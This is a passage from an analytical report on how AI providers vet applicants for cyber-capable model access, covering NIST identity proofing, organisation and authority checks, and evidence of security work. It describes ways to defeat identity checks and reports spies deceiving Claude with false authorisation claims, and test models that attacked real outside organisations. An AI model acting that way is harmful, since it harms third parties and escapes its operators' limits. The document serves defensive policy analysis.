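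Independent researchers have the strongest complaint. Many of them look for flaws in other people's software and report them for a reward, and they often have to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. Both companies reserve exploit development for organisations. An independent researcher using OpenAI's models is therefore limited to Blue, whose model completed 2.0% of OpenAI's advanced requests. She could register a company to apply as an organisation, but that would do little to change the risk of giving her access.

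The terms for individuals have also been less settled. Johnson reports that in late October OpenAI began telling members it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had set their accounts not to share data. Some users were angry because they feared OpenAI would train a competitor on their work. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, then said that members could continue to opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Individuals mostly have to accept such terms or leave, whereas a large company can negotiate them in a contract.

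Defenders outside the United States can apply to both programmes, but they tend to get lower priority. OpenAI's subsidy started with American organisations, and in September the company said it intended to extend it to partner countries in the following weeks. Anthropic's grounds for exclusion in October included the legal environment, and access to its top tier goes through the US government. It is hard to tell how many foreign defenders this has kept out, because OpenAI did not break down its 2,000 organisations and workspaces by country or size, and Anthropic's help page gives no admission figures.

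## Checking who the person and the organisation are

Applicants to either programme have to show who they are before the provider considers what they want to do. An independent researcher can do this with an identity document and a face check. For an organisation such as a hospital, the provider has to find it in official records and then work out whether the person filling in the form acts for it. A check is worth having if it is much harder for an impostor to pass than for an honest applicant, and the checks now in use differ widely in how well they achieve this.

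### Proving a person's identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes guidelines on identity proofing for federal agencies, which other organisations may also follow. The current version, by Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), *Digital Identity Guidelines*, describes three steps:

1. The checker collects enough details to single out one person, such as a name, date of birth, address and government number. NIST calls this resolution.
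2. The checker validates the evidence, which means confirming that the document is genuine and that its details match the issuing authority's records or another reliable source.
3. The checker verifies that the applicant is the person to whom the authority issued the document, typically by comparing her face with the photo.

Anthropic checks identity through Persona, which also processes IDs for OpenAI's programme. Anthropic asks the applicant to photograph a passport, driving licence or national identity card, according to its *Identity verification on Claude* as it stood on 26 August 2026. She may also have to take a live selfie with a phone or webcam. She needs the physical document, because Anthropic refuses scans, screenshots and photos of photos. The process typically takes less than five minutes. On 2 December Anthropic was asking individual applicants to its cyber programme for much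 the same things.

The document check and the selfie guard against different frauds. Document validation has to catch a forged passport that carries the forger's own photo, because the selfie will match it. A stolen passport is genuine and passes validation, so only comparing its photo with the applicant's face can catch the thief. Anthropic says only that applicants "may be asked" for a selfie, and without one the identity check offers little protection against stolen documents.

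Temoshok and colleagues don't allow checkers to verify people by asking for personal details, such as a previous address. This is sensible, since someone who has stolen a person's records often knows the answers. They also require the checker to send the person a notice afterwards, to an address it has validated, explaining how to dispute the check. A victim of identity theft could then learn that someone had applied in their name. Anthropic's page doesn't mention such a notice.

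### What the assurance levels establish

Temoshok and colleagues define three identity assurance levels (IALs), each stricter than the one below.

| Level | Evidence the applicant must show | How the check takes place | Threats it is meant to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One document or account rated "fair" or better | Remotely or on site, with or without staff; automated face comparison is optional | Automated mass enrolment, invented identities, use of leaked personal data |
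| IAL2 | One fair and one "strong" item, two strong items, or one "superior" item | As IAL1, with stricter proof that the applicant owns the evidence | Also targeted attacks, basic forgery, stolen documents, simple deception |
| IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | On site, with a trained agent present or on video at a controlled kiosk; the checker keeps a biometric sample | Also advanced forgery and deception, and people who later deny having enrolled |

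Identity evidence is rated fair, strong or superior, depending on how carefully the issuer checked the holder and how well others can test the evidence. A company ID card is rated fair and a physical driving licence is rated strong. Superior evidence carries data that the issuer has signed cryptographically, so any alteration can be detected. Examples include passports with chips, mobile driving licences and the European Union's digital identity wallet.

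A passport counts as superior evidence only if the checker verifies the digital signature on its chip. If the checker only examines a photo of the page, the passport counts as strong evidence, and IAL2 then requires a second item. A photographed passport and a selfie would therefore be enough evidence for IAL1 but not for IAL2, unless Persona also reads the chip or counts something else, such as the applicant's phone account. Anthropic does not claim a NIST level on its page, and a face scan alone is no reason to assume IAL2.

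Anthropic also refuses mobile driving licences, which NIST rates above the plastic cards that Anthropic accepts. The refusal makes sense if Persona cannot verify the issuer's signature, because a picture of a licence on a phone screen proves very little. Accepting mobile licences with a signature check would make forgery much harder and put little burden on applicants, because a competent forger can print a plausible card but cannot realistically produce a state's digital signature.

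NIST's identity assurance levels cover only natural persons, and the guidelines don't address whether someone is suitable for a service. After a check at IAL3, the highest level, a provider could be very confident of a malware analyst's name and still not know whether she works for the hospital she claims to represent. Requiring IAL3 would also exclude researchers who live far from a checking site. That requirement seems excessive for the lowest access tier, but would be easier to justify for the few administrators who control access to exploit development.

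### How often a check may be wrong

Temoshok and colleagues also set limits on the errors of automated checks:

- A document scanner may accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones.
- Face-comparison software may match two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons, and may fail to match the same person at most once in 100.
- A test that a live person is in front of the camera must let through fewer than 7% of attempts to fool it, for example with a mask.

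If a system only just meets these limits, an attacker has a better chance with a forged document than with a stolen one. A thief who presents someone else's genuine passport will pass the face comparison about once in 10,000 tries, or more often if he chooses a victim who looks like him. A forger who puts his own photo on a fake document will pass the face comparison easily, and the scanner will accept the document up to one time in ten. Checking the details against official records should stop the forger if he has invented a person, but probably won't if he has copied a real person's details.

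Retries make this worse. If each forgery has a 10% chance of passing, then

chance that at least one of *n* forgeries passes = 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

The chance that at least one forgery passes is 27% for three forgeries and 65% for ten. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which overstates the attacker's chances if he keeps making the same mistake. Anthropic gives applicants several attempts within one session and lets anyone it has turned down for the cyber programme reapply after seven days.

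A provider can hardly forbid retries, because at the same limits about 11% of honest applicants (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) would fail on their first attempt. A better response is to watch for one device or one face behind many applications, which NIST's guidelines allow. The limits are minimum standards, so a good supplier may do much better, but Anthropic does not give Persona's error rates.

Applicants who fail usually learn little about why. OpenAI's help page of 21 November says its support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. Withholding these details follows NIST's advice, since a fraudster who learns that only the date of birth was wrong will try another date. But it is hard on honest applicants, who may have failed because of a recent name change or a bad camera. NIST recommends having trained staff who can review such cases by hand.

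Some attackers bypass the camera and feed forged video directly into the checking software. Temoshok and colleagues consider every kind of remote check vulnerable to this, including a live video call with a trained agent. They require checkers to look for virtual cameras and signs that the images were manipulated, and to make random requests during live calls, such as asking applicants to pass an object in front of their face. They acknowledge that capturing images live and testing for a live person cannot stop every such attack.

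A check can also fail without any attacker. The same OpenAI page says the company fixed a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts affected. OpenAI apologised and asked the users to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. It did not say what the fault was or how many accounts it involved. Presumably some people had gained access without a valid check, and if so, OpenAI was right to remove them. But an honest researcher could also have lost access in the middle of an investigation because of a fault in OpenAI's process.

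### False and borrowed identities

Identity checks have also failed in practice. In February 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that a service called OnlyFake was selling realistic images of fake identity documents for $15. A 404 Media reporter used one to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange.

KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to recognise deception, disclosed in July 2024 that it had unknowingly hired a North Korean worker. The worker used an American's stolen identity and a photo altered with AI, and passed four video interviews and a background check. The company noticed only when the new employee's laptop began loading malware. The US Justice Department said that an Arizona woman, sentenced to prison in July 2025, had helped North Koreans use the stolen identities of 68 people to get remote jobs at 309 American companies.

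These hiring cases matter here because Anthropic requires organisations that want Red Team Access to attest that they run background checks. If an applicant uses a stolen identity, the check returns the victim's clean record, not the record of the person on the video call.

An attacker can avoid forgery by paying someone to pass the identity checks with their own passport and face, then hand over the account. The error rates above are irrelevant to this fraud, because the result of every check is correct. NIST's guidelines describe a related deception, in which the victim sends identity documents to an attacker posing as a potential employer.

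There are few reliable figures on the trade in ID-checked accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that a single proxy network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, which gives some idea of the scale of account resale in general. It did not say that those accounts had passed an ID check. If each account had needed a different person, willing or deceived, to pass such a check, the network would have been much more expensive to run.

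For identity checks to work, the provider has to stop people from reusing an identity. When OpenAI introduced checks for organisations using its API in 2025, each ID could verify only one organisation within 90 days, as Biometric Update reported in *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Someone willing to sell the use of their ID could still verify about four organisations a year. The rule also hinders honest consultants who set up accounts for several clients.

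Even an imperfect identity check leaves a name on record. Someone who sells an account registered in their own name can expect to be questioned if the buyer uses it to attack a hospital. This will deter a security professional with a career to lose more than it will deter a person in another country who needs the money.

### Proving that an organisation exists

An organisation applying to Anthropic on 2 December had to give its legal name, address and business registration number, as well as the applicant's own ID. In *API Organization Verification*, which covers its products more generally, OpenAI asked in July for the legal name exactly as it appears in official records, a registered or operating address, and a tax identifier.

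Daybreak has separate application routes for individuals, enterprises and governments. OpenAI may check an enterprise through an intake process for the whole organisation, without asking for an individual's ID. An employee applying on behalf of a large company could therefore complete the process without showing a passport, whereas Anthropic's instructions call for one.

Most of these details are public. For instance, anyone can look up a British company's number and registered address for free. Correct details on a form therefore show that the organisation exists, but are weak evidence about who filled in the form.

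Registering a new company is also cheap, and the company's name can mislead. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The payments company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware, which keeps a separate register. Carroll then obtained an extended validation certificate, a website credential that a certificate company issues after checking that the business legally exists. Some browsers displayed the business name from these certificates beside the web address, so visitors using them saw the payments company's name on his site. His application contained no false information, and the process cost about $177 and took him less than an hour.

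A reviewer can check an organisation's identity by comparing its registration number, place of registration and web domain, giving little weight to its name. The company's age helps too. Anthropic requires small testing firms without the usual accreditations to have been listed in business registers for at least a year. This stops somebody from applying with a newly registered firm, but it doesn't stop somebody who buys a dormant company.

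### Whether the applicant speaks for the organisation

An attacker who wants access in a hospital's name could copy its registration details from a public source and prove his identity with his own passport. His only false claim would be that he works there, and checking the registry and the passport would not reveal the lie.

In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, an analyst's note on the checks OpenAI announced in 2025, Forrester expected developers to have to prove their affiliation with their organisation. In practice, the two companies rely mainly on two indirect signs of affiliation.

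One piece of evidence is the applicant's email address. Anthropic tells organisations to apply from an account with their own email domain, if they have one. This shows that the applicant can read a mailbox there, but so can a temporary contractor, a former employee whose account is still open, or an intruder who has broken into the organisation's email. NIST's guidelines let a checker confirm an email address by sending a code to it, but don't accept that code as proof of identity. They sometimes accept codes sent to a postal address or a phone. An attacker may also register a domain that differs from the real one by a single letter.

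The other sign is the applicant's role. Anthropic accepts an organisation's application only from an owner of its Claude account or an administrator of its Claude Console account. As of 30 November, any user can start an OpenAI enterprise application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it.

How much this requirement proves depends on the account's history. If the hospital has been a customer for two years under a signed contract, its administrator is very likely somebody the hospital trusts. If the account is new, the requirement proves almost nothing, because whoever opens an account becomes its owner. The attacker could open one in the hospital's name and then apply as its administrator.

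Anthropic does not accept company ID cards, although they can help connect a person with an employer and NIST's guidelines rate them as fair evidence of identity. This is probably right for a remote check, since few reviewers would know what a particular hospital's badge looks like and anybody can print one.

A phone call would settle many doubtful cases. The reviewer finds the hospital's number in an independent source, not on the application, and asks to speak to the head of security. An impostor would need somebody inside the hospital to get past this check. The call takes a few minutes of a person's time on each side, which is reasonable for exploit development access but would be a heavy burden for thousands of lower-tier applicants. When an organisation wants to use its access to serve clients, Anthropic asks for the name and title of a company officer who signs off. Asking the same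 of every organisation that applies for the upper tiers would be a small addition, provided somebody contacted the officer.

Once the provider has accepted the administrator, it mostly relies on the organisation to vouch for the other users. In Anthropic's Red Team Access, one application can cover dozens of people. Anthropic asks for the applicant's identity documents and leaves background checks on the team to the employer. Such checks can fail, as they did when KnowBe4 hired someone who was using a stolen identity.

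### Linking a cloud account

Many organisations use Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. Anthropic then asks the applicant to prove control of the organisation's cloud account, which it does in four steps:

1. The applicant signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal and enters the identifier of the cloud account. For AWS this is a 12-digit number, for Google Cloud a project ID, and for Azure a subscription ID and a directory ID.
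2. The portal displays a command for her to run. On AWS she can also use a launch link, and either way creates a "verification role", an identity inside the account with its own permissions.
3. She runs the command in the cloud account and confirms in the portal that she has granted access.
4. The portal checks that the access exists.

The identifiers are not secret, so entering one does not prove that the applicant controls the account. The portal therefore checks for the change the command makes, which the cloud provider allows only if the person has administrative permissions. If the portal finds the change, Anthropic knows that the applicant controls the account or is working with somebody who does. This is better evidence than a statement on a form, and an administrator can provide it in a few minutes. She can link up to ten Google Cloud projects or AWS accounts.

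The check does not show who owns the account. Anybody with a payment card can open an AWS account and become its administrator, so an impostor could create an empty one, run the command and pass. Anthropic could compare the name on the cloud bill or the age of the account with the rest of the application. It could also ask the applicant to add a record to the hospital's web domain settings, which usually only a few people can change. Unlike an account number, the domain is already publicly associated with the hospital.

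An intruder with administrative control could also run the command. This is most likely during a breach, when the organisation wants access urgently. A responder applying then should have a second person confirm the application from a device the intruder has not touched.

The method also carries a risk for administrators, because a fake portal could supply a command that gives an attacker broad access to the account. Administrators should read what the command grants before running it, and find out whether they can remove the role afterwards.

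### Evidence of security work

Defense Access requires only an identity check, a business check, a description of the work and some promises about account security. For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants proof that the organisation does offensive testing. A testing firm needs one of the first four items below in its own name. The last two mostly support applications from smaller firms and organisations' own red teams. The ratings are judgements, since nobody appears to have measured how often applicants fake each kind of evidence.

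| Evidence | How an honest team gets it | How hard it is to fake | Honest teams likely to lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams | Existing members sponsor the team | Very hard; the list is public | Most small firms |
| CVE Numbering Authority listing | The CVE Program authorises the organisation to assign public identifiers to software flaws | Very hard; the list is public | Firms that neither publish software nor coordinate reports of flaws |
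| Testing accreditation, such as CREST, the UK's CHECK scheme or FedRAMP 3PAO | An outside body assesses the firm | Hard; a reviewer can ask the body | New and small firms, and those in countries where clients do not demand it |
| Recent CVE credit | The firm finds and reports a real flaw | Hard to invent, but an attacker with skill can earn one | Firms whose clients keep findings private |
| Testers' certifications, such as OSCP or GPEN | A tester passes an exam | Moderately hard; a real holder may lend their name | Self-taught testers |
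| Redacted report, statement of work or client reference | The team has done a recent job | Easy for a document; harder for a client whom the reviewer contacts | Teams under strict confidentiality agreements |

A testing firm needs only one of the first four, so the route is only as strong as the easiest of them. That is probably the CVE credit, which is getting easier to earn as models get better at finding flaws. Even models much weaker than GPT-6 Cyber can presumably find some in poorly maintained software. A criminal group could use such a model to find a real flaw, report it responsibly and receive the credit. Several credits earned over a number of years would be much better evidence than a single recent one.

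A smaller firm without any of the four can still qualify, but only if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive certifications, and a redacted document or client reference from the last 12 months. This is a fair attempt to let small firms in, but it still excludes consultants who work alone, however good their record, and new firms founded by experienced testers.

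A patient criminal group could meet these conditions too. The US Justice Department said in 2018 that FIN7, a group that stole payment card data, had run a sham penetration-testing company called Combi Security and used its apparent legitimacy to recruit. The company's website described its services and listed several of FIN7's American victims as clients. A reviewer who contacted these supposed clients independently, rather than relying on the website, would have discovered that the listing was false.

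An organisation's own red team needs three kinds of proof, apart from confirming that somebody with authority approves each test:

- The organisation has a security programme. Accepted proof includes the cybersecurity section of an annual report, a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 Type II report (both results of outside audits), or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year.
- The team exists, with a name, a lead and an approximate headcount.
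- The team has done offensive work, as certifications, public research or a redacted internal report can show.

Large companies already have most of the evidence needed to prove that they have a security programme. A medium-sized private manufacturer with two capable testers may have no annual report, certificate or bounty programme, and an audit to obtain a certificate takes time and money. Critical infrastructure operators can instead use a legal security obligation in their sector, together with their listing in the sector's registry. A government red team does not have to prove that it has a security programme.

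Redacted reports are the weakest evidence on the list. Redaction removes the client's name and the system's details, which a reviewer would need to check the report, and a language model can write a convincing fake in minutes. Anthropic prefers links to registries, certification directories and issuers' pages, which let the reviewer get the information from the issuer instead of trusting the applicant's copy. It says that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence also has to match the applicant.

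OpenAI says it may ask an organisation about its cybersecurity capabilities and the work it wants to do, but its application page lists no accepted proofs. Anthropic's published table is more useful to an honest team deciding whether to apply. Impostors can also use the table to see what to collect, but this matters little for memberships and accreditations, which they would still have to earn.

All this evidence is about competence, but a competent person can still be a criminal. In December 2025 two Americans pleaded guilty in a US court to a conspiracy involving attacks with the ALPHV BlackCat ransomware. One had managed incident response at a security company, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. Both would probably have passed an identity check under their own names, and their employers could have given them good references.

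The number of honest small teams that fail for lack of proof is unknown, but the public lists give some indication. FIRST members and CVE Numbering Authorities each number in the hundreds worldwide, so most small testing firms cannot be on either list. Their Red Team Access will usually depend on an accreditation, a CVE credit or the route for smaller firms.

### Stored documents and lists of defenders

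Whoever runs these checks has to collect passport images, selfies and the names of people who do security work, all of which are useful to an attacker. A passport image and a selfie can help a thief impersonate their owner in another company's identity check. An attacker could use a list of approved users to choose which accounts to steal, because safeguards are already relaxed for those accounts. Red teams' applications also include the name of the team's lead and sometimes a report on weaknesses.

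Persona collects and holds the IDs and selfies for Anthropic. Anthropic does not copy the images to its own systems but can view them through Persona, for example when somebody appeals. Anthropic says Persona must delete the data within limits Anthropic has set, but does not say what they are. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* also notes that Anthropic gives no retention period, and reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has raised concerns about sensitive identity data being concentrated with vendors. That concern applies here because Persona also works for OpenAI, so one breach could expose defenders from both programmes.

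In October 2025 the chat service Discord confirmed that an intruder had compromised an outside customer service provider and may have obtained photos of government IDs from about 70,000 users. Discord said the provider had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. It named the provider as 5CA, which denied that its own systems were involved. The provider mainly handled customer support rather than identity checks, but the case shows how ID photos can remain available after the automatic check is over. Appeals are a weak point because a human reviewer needs to see the document.

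The surest way to protect identity documents is not to keep them. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says that Yoti, the company that checks users' ages, deletes selfies and document images as soon as it has finished, and that Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. A cyber programme also has to know whose account it is, but it could keep the name and the result and delete the images.

Temoshok and colleagues say the record of a check should include the type of document, who issued it and which methods the checker used. At the first two levels, the record does not need to include an image of the passport or the face. Temoshok and colleagues also require checkers to collect only what they need, publish how long they keep biometric data and tell people about a breach as quickly as possible.

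If the checker deleted everything immediately, a reviewer could not compare an applicant's face with those of earlier applicants to find one person using several names, and an appeal would have to start with a new photo. To enforce a limit on reuse like OpenAI's 90-day rule, the checker also has to keep some record of each document, such as a code computed from the document number with a secret key. Someone who stole the codes without the key could not easily recover the numbers. Keeping images for a short period, and longer only for cases under appeal, would preserve most of the benefit at much lower risk.

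Digital documents could reduce the problem further, because the holder of a mobile licence can share selected details without handing over an image of the whole card. Anthropic does not accept mobile licences, so this is not an option for now.

The list of defenders needs separate protection. Persona has to know whose passport it is checking, but not that the person is applying for relaxed cyber safeguards. If the provider keeps the purpose of the check and the resulting tier in its own systems, an intruder at Persona would find passports but couldn't tell from its records which ones belong to red teams. The purpose would be harder to hide from Persona if the provider sent defenders through a dedicated form. The 30 August version of Anthropic's help page *Identity verification* refers to "fraud prevention partners" in the plural, and the list could leak from each additional partner that learns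 why somebody is applying.

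## Checking authority over the systems concerned

After confirming that a hospital exists and that a responder works there, a provider still needs to check whether she may do the requested work on that system at that time. This permission has to come from the system's owner, so a passport or testing accreditation can't establish it. A tester may have permission to scan a web server but not to take it offline, or to test it this week but not next. Cloud companies also reassign network addresses, so an address that a client used on Monday may belong to someone else by Friday.

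### What counts as authority

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as of 26 November 2026, permits security research and testing if the work is legal and meets at least one of three conditions: the user owns or operates the system, the owner has authorised the work, or the work falls within the scope of a bug bounty or a vulnerability disclosure policy (an organisation's published terms for people who report flaws).

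OpenAI has a similar rule for Daybreak that covers data as well as systems, which matters to responders because they spend much of their time reading logs and files. OpenAI also prohibits work "in excess of granted authorization", so a tester with a valid contract breaks the rule if she moves on to a server the contract doesn't cover.

Both companies treat operating a system as sufficient authority to attack it, but often it isn't. A contractor may run a hospital's servers even though the hospital never agreed to let it attack them.

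### Promises in place of proof

In its published rules, neither company asks for evidence of permission for each system. Both programmes rely mainly on attestation, meaning the applicant formally states that something is true and the provider takes the statement on trust. In August OpenAI listed its controls as identity verification, account security, monitoring, approved-use restrictions and "legal attestations". Its addendum for participants limited access to the customer's own staff and to legitimate, defensive and authorised purposes, and treated some violations as a material breach of contract. OpenAI acknowledges on its enterprise application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that asking for identification and a professional use case will not prevent all misuse.

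Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. Teams confirm this when they apply, before they have planned most of the tests, so it is in effect a promise about future behaviour. Anthropic's list for testing firms doesn't include this confirmation, although these firms mostly work on other people's systems. Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorised to test critical systems, but the requirement refers to types of system rather than individual ones, such as a particular power station.

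Anthropic's approval also depends more on the kind of work than on the target. When Anthropic (2026) emailed an applicant to the older, single-level programme in early September about blocked requests, it referred to activity "within the dual-use scope of your approval".

Attestations have some value, though they do little to deter a foreign intelligence service. If a provider discovers unauthorised testing, it can end access for a broken promise without proving harm. A firm with assets and a reputation has something to lose by lying, and a careless manager may stop to ask who owns the server before signing.

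### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002, and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were using it for defensive testing. This deception allowed them to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Anthropic banned accounts over the next ten days as it traced the operation.

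*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, reports that independent researchers disputed the claim that this was an unprecedented automated attack. The operators' cover story matters here however much of the attack Claude carried out by itself. But Anthropic is the only source for the cover story, since it holds the logs.

Campbell and colleagues found that models refused students more often when the students said they were authorised. In GTG-1002, spies made much the same claim and the model helped them. These cases are weak evidence of how often such claims work, because they involve different models, and the spies kept up a role over a long campaign while the students sent single prompts. But GTG-1002 is reason enough for a provider to give almost no weight to a user's claim to be authorised.

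Checking the operators' identities would have made the campaign harder, but a state can set up a registered security firm with real employees. The operators falsely claimed that their targets had agreed to be tested, which any one of the 30 organisations could have exposed if asked. The most useful evidence of authority therefore comes from the target's owner, through a channel the applicant doesn't control.

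Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports that the operating model of the 2025 campaign had since spread to every class of actor the company investigated. One extortionist claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. If the claim is true, both companies had paid this person for legitimate reports and could have given a genuine reference, but that reference would not have shown that the person had permission for the intrusion.

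### An in-house team on its own servers

When the hospital's own testers want to attack its file servers, all the evidence of authority is inside the hospital. An inventory shows who owns the machines, and the head of security can approve the test in writing, with a date and a list of systems. Anthropic's rule about advance approval fits this case well, although Anthropic does not ask to see the approvals. OpenAI's published rules require authorisation but not confirmation of advance approval.

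It is unclear which systems count as the hospital's own. Anthropic describes internal use as work on "your own organization's code, products, and infrastructure". A manager could easily take this to include the scanner and the hosted patient records, although the hospital may not be able to authorise a test of either. Authority to test rented servers is also partial. Amazon Web Services, for instance, lets customers test their own resources on a list of permitted services without asking first, but restricts some kinds of test, such as simulated denial-of-service attacks.

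Neither programme explains who can authorise a test of a shared system. A hospital can largely solve this problem itself by naming each system's owner in the approval and attaching permission from any outside owner. For a planned test, this might take an afternoon, most of it spent waiting for replies.

### An outside firm on a client's network

A testing firm usually has the best paperwork for showing authority. Before a job, the firm and the client sign a statement of work and rules of engagement, which typically list the addresses in scope, the dates, the forbidden techniques and whom to call if something breaks. Neither provider's rules require the firm to submit these documents for each job. Anthropic may see a redacted statement of work from a small firm without accreditation, but that shows only that the firm had a client within the past year.

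A genuine contract can come from a party that has no authority over the system being tested. In September 2019, sheriff's deputies in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested two testers from the security company Coalfire who had broken into the county courthouse at night. The state's judicial branch had hired them to test its security, but the county owned the building, and the sheriff said the state had no power to authorise a break-in there. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020. This was a physical test, but the same dispute could arise if a company authorised an attack on a server that belonged to its parent company.

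### Work and products for customers

The firm also needs the AI provider's permission to work for clients. Anthropic divides use into four types, with these rules as of 2 December 2026:

| Type of use | Who directs the model | What a customer receives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The approved organisation's staff, or an independent researcher working within a bounty's rules | Not applicable | Every tier covers it |
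| Managed service | The approved firm's staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | Open; needs separate approval |
| Constrained product | The company that built the product | Results from a defensive tool, without the model's raw output | Open for Defense Access with data retention; needs separate approval |
| Unconstrained product | Possibly the customer | Possibly the model's raw output | Not available |

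In October Anthropic was accepting applications for external use only for managed services, not products. It counted a tool as a product even if customers could only trigger or configure it. An organisation has to join the programme before it can apply, and it needs a separate approval for each service or product. Reviews take about a week. Anthropic can remove an organisation that serves customers without approval.

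A firm seeking approval for a managed service describes how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. The company officer who signs off works for the firm, not the client. After approval, Anthropic's published rules don't require the firm to name each new client or show that the client agreed to the test. In October, Anthropic specified that the work must be on code and systems that the customer owns or operates. The December definition omits this requirement, although the Usage Policy still applies.

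Anthropic's categories mostly control who can steer the model. They make it harder for a client to misuse Claude directly, but a dishonest client could still hire a managed service to test a competitor's website by claiming to own it. The service's staff would have to notice the false claim, because nothing in the application would alert Anthropic.

OpenAI bars Daybreak customers from embedding their access in products for others or using it in customer-facing work. Its rules for consultancies are less clear, because it lets testers work on a client's systems with explicit authorisation but reserves Daybreak for "approved internal use only". A firm whose own staff run the model and send the client a report probably complies, because the client never gets access. The firm would be wise to ask OpenAI before the job starts.

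OpenAI's partner programme is for firms that want to build services or products on Daybreak. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says safeguards for partners "can include" defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight, depending on the work. Partners agree the boundaries of each engagement with the client and keep access to the model themselves. By 2 December, OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* described two routes, product integrations and managed services operated by the partner's staff. The partner programme is the closest either company comes to requiring an agreed scope for each job. But "can include" leaves open which jobs need one, and OpenAI does not say whether it checks the scope with the client.

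### A responder and an attacker's server

The hardest case begins when the hospital's logs show that the ransomware fetched its tools from a server elsewhere. A hosting company owns the server, and the customer renting it may be a small business whose website the gang has hijacked. The responder might want to do several things, each with a different basis in authority:

- **Analyse a copy of the malware from the hospital's own disk.** The hospital controls the disk and can authorise this. Both programmes include malware analysis in their lowest tiers, and nobody would expect her to ask the gang for permission.
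- **Download other tools that the gang left openly accessible on the server.** She would be taking files from a machine whose owner has not agreed, although anyone with the address could do the same. The answer may depend on local law.
- **Log in with a password she found in the malware.** This could reveal other victims, but without the owner's permission or a legal order it is unauthorised access, however good her reasons. US computer crime law contains no explicit exception for victims who break into an attacker's server.

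Evidence of authority could be a message from the hosting company, consent from the business renting the server, or a request from police acting under a warrant. The responder may have none of these on a Saturday night. A similar problem could have arisen at Hugging Face, where the intruder started from a third party's sandbox, because anyone who wanted to examine it would have needed the cooperation of the company that ran it.

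In August, OpenAI's abuse policy for participants expressly allowed incident response and malware analysis as long as the work did not "target live systems without authorization". This usefully separates studying a copy from accessing someone else's server. The November help page is less clear. It requires users to own, operate or have explicit authorisation to analyse any data they work on. OpenAI surely does not intend this, but read literally, the rule would require the responder to get permission from other victims before analysing their stolen files, even if the gang had left them on the hospital's own disk.

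Anthropic's definition of internal use also leaves the case unclear, because a tool copied from someone else's server is not the hospital's code, product or infrastructure. Both companies could fix this by stating in one sentence that responders may analyse material they have lawfully obtained but need permission to interact with a live system.

### Stronger checks

Providers could get better evidence of authority in at least three ways. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires any of them in its published rules. The times below are rough estimates.

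| Check | What it would show | Time needed | What it cannot cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of control over each target domain or cloud account | Somebody with administrative control agreed to the test | Minutes for one domain; days if the organisation has to approve the change | Most private networks and devices, malware samples, administrators who lack the owner's permission |
| Signed scope document with an expiry date | Who authorised which work, where and until when | About an hour for a planned test; repeated updates during an incident | Whether the signer had the right to authorise it |
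| Client's countersignature | The client knows about the job and agreed to it | A day or two normally; minutes by phone if the right person answers | Machines the client does not control, or a client that lies about what it owns |

A domain's owner can prove control of it by placing a random code from the provider in the domain's settings or on the website, where the provider checks for it. Companies that issue website certificates already do this automatically. A code in the domain's settings is weak evidence of authority to test the server behind it, because the owner can point the domain at any public address, including a hospital's server. A code on the server itself is better evidence. For cloud systems, linking a cloud account during an application to Anthropic already proves control of the account from which the organisation uses Claude. Anthropic could ask for the same proof for each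 cloud account under test.

A signed scope document becomes more useful when software can read it. The software would sit between an AI agent and the network, and allow an action only if all of these conditions hold:

valid signature **and** target on the list **and** permitted type of action **and** start time ≤ now ≤ end time.

This would catch honest mistakes as well as some lies. Anthropic's own cyber tests show why catching mistakes matters. The company disclosed that three of its models, running without the usual classifiers and monitoring, reached real outside organisations during these tests. One model scanned around 9,000 targets before compromising a company, and stopped once it identified the target as real, dpa (2026) reports. Anthropic attributed the incidents more to its testing infrastructure and procedures than to the models' alignment.

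SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) describes another case from January 2026. A misconfigured test environment gave an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 access to the open internet, and the model gained administrator access to a third party's system while treating its actions as an authorised part of the test. A list of permitted addresses enforced outside the model would probably have helped, but checking the operators' identities would not have, because they were running Anthropic's own evaluation.

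OpenAI recommends that Daybreak customers specify which systems and actions they have authorised and enforce those limits with permission profiles. However, the customer writes the profile, so it guards against accidents but not against a customer who lists someone else's server. If a tester's client had to sign the list and OpenAI checked the signature, a dishonest tester would find it harder to include systems they had no permission to test.

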